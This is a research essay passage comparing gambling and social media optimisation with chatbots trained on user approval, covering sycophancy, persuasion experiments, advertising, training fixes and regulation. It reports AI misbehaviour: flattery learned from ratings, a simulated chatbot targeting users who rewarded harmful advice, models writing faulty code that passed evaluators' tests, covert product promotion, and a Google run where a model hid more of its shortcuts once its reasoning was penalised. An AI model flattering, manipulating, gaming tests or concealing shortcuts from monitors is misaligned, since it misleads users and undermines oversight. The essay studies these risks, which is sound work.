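The first step is hardly in doubt, since sports bettors overestimated their returns and slot machine players mistook disguised losses for wins. Parlays are the best evidence for the second step, because they attract the bettors with the most mistaken forecasts and bookmakers keep a larger share of the money bet on them. The shaded point spreads that Levitt described are weaker evidence, because later data showed a much smaller gain. These examples all concern money, though. For approval, the evidence for the second step is paid raters' mild preference for agreement and experiments in which people liked a chatbot that took their side.

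The third step requires a search that can find human errors without being given them in advance. Dezfouli and colleagues built an algorithm that did this in the laboratory, under much easier conditions than a real app would offer. Social media feeds also ended up promoting quarrels, although Facebook and X apparently never set out to do so. The only relevant evidence for the fourth step comes from studies of language models, such as the simulation by Williams and colleagues in which a chatbot learned to identify the users who rewarded harmful advice.

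Much depends on what counts as "strong enough". A search has to come up with a new practice and then detect that it scores better, and large companies are very good at detecting. In the earlier example with invented ratings, manipulating only the susceptible 2% of users raised the average rating by 0.06 points out of 10. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, a test with n ratings of each version reaches the usual threshold of two standard errors when

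2 × 2 × √(2/n) = 0.06

which gives an n of about 8,900. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many ratings very quickly. But a test can only select a practice that somebody, or some program, has already tried.

### Where the comparison is weak

In gambling, people usually devised the practices deliberately. Telnaes, for example, designed the virtual reel, and other designers used it to produce extra near-misses. So a sceptic can fairly say that casinos show what clever designers do when they want revenue, and that an algorithm with no knowledge of psychology may not learn the same practices.

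This is a good objection to treating slot machines as evidence for the third step, but it is less reassuring about language models. RLHF can't teach an answer that the model would never give, but a model that has learned from human writing can already produce flattery, guilt trips and sales patter, so training only has to make them more common. AI companies also employ designers, and a company that wanted its chatbot to push a product could instruct it to.

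Most people who gamble choose to, and many have good reasons. The bettors Brown and colleagues studied, for example, valued their apps at more than their overoptimism cost them. If AI follows the same pattern, most people will be right to use it and a minority will suffer serious harm.

That forecast is plausible, and a small minority of a billion users is still a lot of people. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after releasing GPT-5. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been ill or lonely anyway, so the figures don't measure how much harm the chatbot did.

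Heavy users could also have an outsized effect on the score, much as problem gamblers do on casino revenue, because they have more chances to rate the chatbot. If 5% of users each gave ten times as many ratings as each of the others, they would supply about 34% of all ratings. Revenue from a flat subscription fee depends less on heavy users, since every subscriber pays the same.

Casinos and social media feeds are also a biased sample, because they are well known for exploits that worked. Few people write about slot machines that players ignored. Most ideas fail even at companies that test carefully, as Kohavi and colleagues found at Microsoft. Many businesses also make money by saving people from mistakes, including price comparison sites, spelling checkers and accountants. So we can't tell from the notorious cases how often an optimizer finds an exploit, or how often it finds something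 people are glad to have.

The four-step argument survives this objection because its conclusion is only that a search will find some errors. Estimating how many, or how serious they are, requires studies that report failures as well as successes, and the results of those studies are mixed. El and Zou found mostly small increases in bad behaviour, while Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in fewer than half of their comparisons. Chatbot companies may also be among the businesses that save people from error. Someone can ask a chatbot what a ten-leg parlay is really worth, and the company that owns it has no stake in the answer unless a bookmaker is paying it.

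Approval also has an advantage over gambling revenue as a goal. A thumbs-up usually means that someone got what they wanted, whereas every dollar a casino keeps is one that a customer has lost. The history of gambling is a poor guide to which errors AI will exploit, because the two reward different errors. False hope of winning is very profitable for a bookmaker but does little for a chatbot's ratings, while the pleasure of being agreed with raises a chatbot's ratings but earns a bookmaker little.

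But people's approval is only as reliable as their ability to judge what they are approving. The trained models that Wen and colleagues studied wrote faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators designed. Gamblers eventually find out how much money they lost, but someone who got bad advice in a friendly tone may never learn that it was bad.

AI companies also have control that nobody has over a market. They design their own reward signals and can retrain a model that behaves badly, whereas nobody decides which gym contracts competition will favour. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days.

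Social media companies had this control too, and how they used it depended on how much user activity they stood to lose. Facebook stopped giving weight to the angry emoji, and activity did not fall, but Zuckerberg resisted extending another fix that might have reduced it. The GPT-4o episode was somewhat similar. OpenAI released the update despite some testers' doubts, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to it daily. When OpenAI withdrew the update, it restored a version from late March, which was also among the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "too sycophant-y". Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

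Kleinberg and colleagues consider return visits a better measure than time spent, but in this case users returned more often to the flattering version. A few days or weeks of testing may be too short for people to tire of flattery, or they may not tire of it.

### How much influence can optimisation add?

The largest study of AI trained to influence people is about politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. They instructed the models to persuade people. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

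To make the chatbot more persuasive, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. This is close to RLHF, but the score predicts a change of opinion instead of approval, and the reward model only selects replies and doesn't change the model that writes them.

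On two open models, this raised the average shift in opinion by roughly a third, from 7.3 points to about 9.6. The abstract's "as much as 51%" is a maximum. On commercial models that their developers had already trained heavily, it added only 0.63 points to a shift of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models' replies varied less, which left the reward model with little to select from. They also think that a reward model that could select among different persuasive strategies would do better.

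The table shows how four changes affected persuasion and the share of the models' factual claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate.

| Change | Shift in opinion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on 9,000 successful conversations (open models) | +0.26, possibly chance | +4.89 |
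| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling a model to make up facts | −0.73, possibly chance | −2.51 |

The third row is the most troubling, because OpenAI had presumably not trained GPT-4o to change anyone's politics. The newer model is dated 27 March 2025, so it may well be the late-March version that OpenAI restored after the failed update. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between the two versions, so they can't tell whether approval training was responsible.

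Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence worked best of eight strategies, which included storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Under the most persuasive combination of methods, the models made nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation (30% of 22.5), compared with about one on average (16% of 5.6). The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product, since deliberate fabrication didn't make the models more persuasive.

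Changing someone's mind with true and relevant facts isn't an exploit. Persuasion begins to look like one when a person gives weight to a stream of claims they have no time to check, almost a third of which are wrong. The experiments don't show how many participants would have rejected the conversation if they had known how many of the claims were wrong.

Information about the listener added surprisingly little to AI's persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues told models each person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also trained the models on details such as age and party. This added an average of 0.43 points to an opinion shift of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point. The result counts against the fear that AI will learn a different way to persuade each person. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, targeting worked because the researchers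 had written users who differed sharply.

However, a small average effect could hide a large effect on a few vulnerable people. If personal information moved 2% of people by an extra 20 points and nobody else, the average would rise by 0.4 points, almost exactly what the study found. The researchers think it more likely that people respond to the same arguments in much the same way. That seems right for politics, but it may not be for flattery or gambling. Age and party are also much cruder information than the records Calo had in mind, which would show what had worked on the same person before.

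A month later, 36% to 42% of the shift produced by GPT-4o remained. But the participants were paid volunteers, and few people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about policy. Opinions of candidates may also be harder to change. In an experiment described in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

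### What later experiments added

Two studies published in 2026 tested whether AI can change what people do. One of them, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. It found no evidence that the conversations that changed opinions most also changed behaviour most. So a company that trained a model to shift opinions would not necessarily get more signatures or sales, and the opinion results can't be used to forecast either.

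The other study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people. Its 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. After two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still about 4 points behind. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

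The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI match the debaters, who wrote about 51 words per message and took about a minute and a half. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words almost instantly. This suggests that the AI won by writing more rather than by finding a weakness that debaters had missed. The result fits poorly with the idea of a search uncovering hidden flaws in human judgement, but a business can profit just as well from producing more text, which costs it little.

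*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a shopping experiment, which is closer to the businesses in this comparison. In it, 2,012 regular readers each chose an e-book to keep. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so these books were no better than the rest, and someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, averaged over all participants. People who noticed no promotion count as zero.

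| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Recommended by a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Recommended by a chatbot told to persuade unnoticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

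A short instruction was enough to get these chatbots to sell books, though nobody had trained them to do it. Five leading models from different companies all followed the instruction with similar success. Labels, the usual legal remedy for hidden advertising, made no significant difference to what people chose.

Salvi and colleagues also ran something close to the disclosure test. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted and how, that share fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had met a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1 point among those who had used search. Some people therefore rejected their choice once they knew about the promotion, but most who had kept their book still kept it. Many may not have minded because so little was at stake, and they might mind more if they were choosing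 a mortgage.

### Are AI companies moving towards time and money?

The objection that AI is trained on approval rather than money or time holds only while companies pursue approval. In 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman called combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). OpenAI later projected in internal documents that it would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026. On 16 January 2026, it announced advertisements for American adults on ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month tiers, and it began testing them on 9 February (OpenAI, 2026).

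OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on 31 August that it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, from tens of thousands of advertisers. ChatGPT then had more than a billion weekly users, so this was at most about a dollar per user per year. A subscriber on the $8-a-month tier pays that much in four days. Advertising is therefore still a weak motive for OpenAI compared with subscriptions, though probably not where the many users who pay nothing are concerned.

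OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from answers, and not let them influence those answers or appear near topics such as health or politics. The company also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." If OpenAI keeps these promises, it will avoid the most direct way that casinos and social media feeds came to exploit people.

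The promise about time doesn't cover other measures of engagement. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. OpenAI has also said that it considers usage patterns along with ratings in its A/B tests. In June 2026, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reported that people use ChatGPT more often over time.

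OpenAI argues that people return because its product is useful, and that is often true. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trains models directly on return visits. But a company that builds several versions of a model and releases the one that brings the most people back is still optimising for return visits, in fewer and larger steps than direct training would take.

Advertising gives AI companies more reason to encourage frequent use, because each question is another chance to show an advertisement. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that when the search consultancy SE Ranking tested 50,000 prompts, advertisements appeared on 25% to 30% of commercial queries, about as often as in Google's AI Mode. A company could therefore earn more from ten short visits than from one long one, even if nobody tries to increase the time users spend.

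So far, ChatGPT's ads seem to work badly. *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reports that the price of a thousand views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) calculates that a click is worth about $0.26 to an advertiser at Google's rate of return, while one known advertiser paid $1.72. Either prices will have to fall further or the ads will have to sell more.

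In the book experiment, putting sponsored books first in a chatbot's list barely changed what people chose, but having the chatbot recommend them more than doubled their share. This suggests a way to sell more, but OpenAI's principles rule it out, and using it would break a public promise. The pressure to sell more could also affect the part of the system that picks the advertisements. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a specially trained language model that reads the conversation and nominates advertisements to go with it. If OpenAI trains that model on clicks or sales, it will be optimizing for money, and it could learn to offer people loans when they are most worried, without any change to ChatGPT's answer.

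## Which checks work on AI systems trained on feedback?

Training improves a chatbot on whatever measure its developer chooses, so the most direct check is to choose a better measure. People usually rate advice before they know whether it was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the rating comes after the outcome is known.

### Asking for a verdict after the outcome

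Liang and colleagues trained small chatbots to advise customers in a simulated shop. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot sees a table of the products' features, but the customer has to ask. Training then takes four steps:

1. The customer questions the chatbot and decides whether to buy.
2. Another language model simulates the consequences, for example that the television arrives and doesn't have 8K resolution.
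3. The customer, who now knows this, compares the chatbot's service with the service in another conversation and picks the better one.
4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of answers that customers picked.

Ordinary RLHF doesn't show the customer the simulated consequences, so the customer has to guess them, and the chatbot can influence the guess. Suppose the customer wants 8K resolution and none of the three televisions has it. The researchers valued an unsuitable purchase at −1, no purchase at 0 and the cheapest suitable product at 1. If the chatbot admits that nothing suits, the customer gets 0. If it recommends a television anyway and the customer is 90% convinced that it has 8K, the customer expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8. A customer who rates the chatbot immediately will therefore rate the lie above the honest answer. After delivery, the customer knows that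 the purchase was worth −1 and will rate the honest answer higher.

When simulated customers gave feedback immediately, satisfaction rose during training, but the average value of their purchases fell below zero. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each try one of two trained chatbots.

| Result | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on verdicts after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
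| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally right after talking to them. An A/B test based on those ratings would not have shown that one chatbot had sold most of its buyers something they wanted to return.

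These are large effects, but language models played the customers throughout the training, and real people only tried the trained chatbots. Shopping also suits the method unusually well because product features, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, are easy to verify. If someone asks whether to confront their sister, the simulator can only estimate how she will react. If it predicts that most confrontations go well, training would teach the chatbot to recommend them. The method also reduced flattery only slightly. On a standard sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate verdicts 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667.

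Developers could instead ask real users a week later what they think of the advice, but many wouldn't answer. Hindsight also helps most with mistakes that people eventually discover, and a user whom a chatbot flattered into a long quarrel might still think the advice was good.

### Other changes to the score

A developer can also give users' ratings less weight. In the earlier RLHF example, training raised flattery from 50% of answers to 88%. If the ratings had a fifth of their original weight, training would still raise it to 60%. A lower weight therefore works properly only if another part of the score rewards accuracy.

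The best evidence from a real product still comes from Facebook, where users saw less misinformation after the company stopped counting the angry emoji. According to *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI also changed how it uses feedback after withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI didn't explain the change, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributed to the lower sycophancy scores that followed.

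Developers could train AI systems on users' stated preferences instead of ratings of single answers. A chatbot trained on what Ibrahim and colleagues' participants said they wanted would presumably flatter less, but the company might lose customers to a more agreeable rival. In Milli and colleagues' test on tweets, using stated preferences also did not remove attacks on the other political side.

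A language model can also judge answers against written principles, so that an answer doesn't score higher just for pleasing the user. The judge can still miss problems, as the failed vetoes in Williams and colleagues' experiment showed. Principles also have little effect if other parts of the score outweigh them. OpenAI's published guidelines already included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the GPT-4o update.

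Penalising the visible signs of bad behaviour can make the behaviour harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well on a task without properly doing it) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model wrote about shortcuts 61% less, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

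According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. If shortcuts themselves rose by that much, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. This was a small run that Google didn't use for any product, and it involved tasks rather than conversations with users. Still, a developer who penalised a chatbot for gushing might similarly get one that flatters people in a drier tone.

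### What companies promise and what outsiders can check

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI promised to judge ChatGPT less by time spent or clicks than by whether people had done what they came for. It also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness. But users in the GPT-4o A/B test also returned more often to the flattering version. Nobody outside the company can see how much weight OpenAI gives return visits when choosing between two models.

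After that episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its release tests. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. These changes address what went wrong in April 2025. Outsiders can test released models, as Cheng and colleagues did with 11, but they can't see which versions a company rejected, or whether it has ever given up a popular model because of a bad sycophancy score.

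Passing one kind of test may also be weak evidence of passing another. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 14 pages to harmful manipulation and has a section on testing by outside organisations. But it treats manipulation as misuse, in which someone uses the model to manipulate other people. A model that had learned to flatter its own users could do well on such an assessment.

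Outsiders can check visible features more easily. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has suggested a break during long sessions, in a message with a button marked "Keep chatting". The message is easy to dismiss, like the TikTok tools that the European Commission criticised. Anyone can confirm that it appears, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures on how many people then stop.

Even a small test can show that a feature is unreliable. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa describes a test of ChatGPT's alerts to parents in which two of the four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate how often the alerts fail, but enough to show that parents can't rely on them.

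### The EU's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It has also banned systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

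Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. For manipulative techniques, the system must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the company intended to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. According to the Commission's guidelines, a system can learn manipulative techniques without its developer intending it. The law therefore seems to cover exploits that a system learns this way during training.

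The requirement of significant harm excludes most of the behaviour that researchers have measured. The chatbot that told a transplant patient not to worry about a missed dose would probably meet it. A chatbot that makes people a little less willing to apologise probably would not, and neither would a companion that keeps someone talking for another minute and a half. But a chatbot that did either of these things to millions of people could cause a lot of harm in total without seriously harming any of them.

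Regulators would also struggle to prove that someone would otherwise have decided differently. The best evidence would be an experiment comparing two versions of the chatbot, but usually only the company can run that experiment on its users.

No regulator seems to have fined a chatbot maker under either ban. Italy fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million, but it used the EU's privacy law. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists failings in age checks among the reasons for that fine. A regulator can test an age check without proving that anyone's behaviour changed.

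### American companion chatbot laws

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Companies must tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. They also need a procedure for responding when users mention suicide or self-harm. California's law, SB 243, followed in January 2026. It requires a similar notice wherever a reasonable person might be misled. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break. Mills notes that people can sue under the California law without waiting for a regulator to act.

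The reminder comes only after three hours, so it won't appear when a companion begs someone to stay at the end of a 15-minute chat, as Jessie did in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. Nobody seems to have measured whether either law has changed how people use companions.

A chatbot can also contradict the notice shown alongside it. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips describes asking characters on Character.AI in November 2026 whether they were human. A character who claimed to be a time traveler and an imitation Oscar Wilde both said yes. Few adults would believe the imitation Wilde, but a child might believe the same claim from a more ordinary character.

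California considered rules that more directly addressed the methods compared here. An early version of SB 243 would have made companies take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Another bill, AB 1064, would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots could foreseeably put validating a user's beliefs ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that such broad restrictions might end up banning minors from using chatbots at all.

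That objection has some merit, because nearly any chatbot will occasionally agree with a child who is wrong. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues more generally against bans and age verification, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that a patchwork of laws would be hard to comply with. But parental controls have the same weakness as betting limits, since they protect only families who use them.

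### Federal investigations

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots. The companies included OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker. The commission asked, among other things, how they make money from engagement and how they develop and approve characters. The answers could show which metrics each company tries to increase. Outsiders otherwise learn this mainly from leaks and lawsuits.

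However, the FTC used its power to conduct general studies, which have no specific law enforcement purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warns that such studies can take years, and the FTC does not appear to have published a report from this one.

In October 2026, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, the agency confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each set of demands is 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies.

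This investigation seems to be more about safety incidents than flattery, and it has not established that either company broke the law. But the FTC can act against companies that mislead their customers, which could make their public promises easier to enforce. If OpenAI's internal documents showed that it was training ChatGPT to increase the time people spend using it, its promise not to do so would become evidence against the company. It would be harder to accuse a company of deception if it had made no such promise.

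### Lawsuits against chatbot makers

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's plans, and OpenAI denied responsibility. In November, the plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits accused the company of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

These plaintiffs may have an easier time than people suing over social media feeds, because Section 230 covers what users post, and a chatbot's replies come from the company's own software. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the question. Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion companies.

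Lawsuits can clearly affect a small company. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats in November 2025. Its maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It's unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy, because the company also said that AI entertainment had been costly to develop.

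Bankruptcy doesn't necessarily end the product. Brinsa reports a $10 million bid for a package that includes the app and its users' chat histories. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. A buyer who obtained the histories would have a record of what kept each person talking, which is close to what Calo feared in 2014.

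A court also has to decide whether a chatbot caused a particular death, which is even harder than deciding whether Instagram harmed KGM. Because the cases concern extreme harm to a few people, they give companies a strong reason to stop chatbots from discussing suicide in dangerous ways, but much less reason to stop them from telling other users that they are right.

### What could a rule measure?

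Britain requires each spin of an online slot to take at least 2.5 seconds. The rule works partly because an inspector can time any game and know that every player gets the same minimum. A chatbot may answer two people differently, so an inspector who gets good advice from it learns little about what it tells someone else.

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in half of its conversations with a vulnerable 2% of its users, and never to anyone else. An inspector who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations will find one harmful one on average, and has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding none. An inspector who poses as a vulnerable user in 100 conversations will find about 50. A rule for such a system should therefore limit harm within each group of users, because the average rate can be low even when the rate in one group is high.

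The inspector still has to know which groups to test. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a model learned to target people who liked red, a trait nobody would have thought to check. George and colleagues propose flagging users whose behaviour drifts outside the ordinary range. An inspector could do this without guessing the trait, but would need access to users' records.

Where a system can behave the same way for everyone, the rule can be almost as simple as the one for slot machines. For example, a rule could require companion apps to let people leave when they say goodbye, unless they have chosen a character who objects. De Freitas and colleagues checked this behaviour from outside the companies, using 1,200 goodbyes on six apps, so a regulator could do it too. Inspectors could also use separate accounts to describe the same quarrel to a chatbot from each side. If the chatbot tells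 both people that they are entirely in the right, it has flattered at least one of them.

A time limit, like the one Meta accepted for children, would work no matter what the chatbot said. It might suit companion apps, but on a general chatbot it would also cut off someone halfway through their tax return.

Regulators could also look at the score itself. Ontario's regulator could read a slot machine's true payback in its PAR sheet, and regulators could similarly require an AI company to record which signals it trains on, how much weight each has, and how the results differ between groups of users. They could then forbid particular signals, such as time spent or children's ratings, without having to predict what a model would learn from them. The record would have to cover release decisions too, because a company can also optimise for return visits by choosing which model to release.
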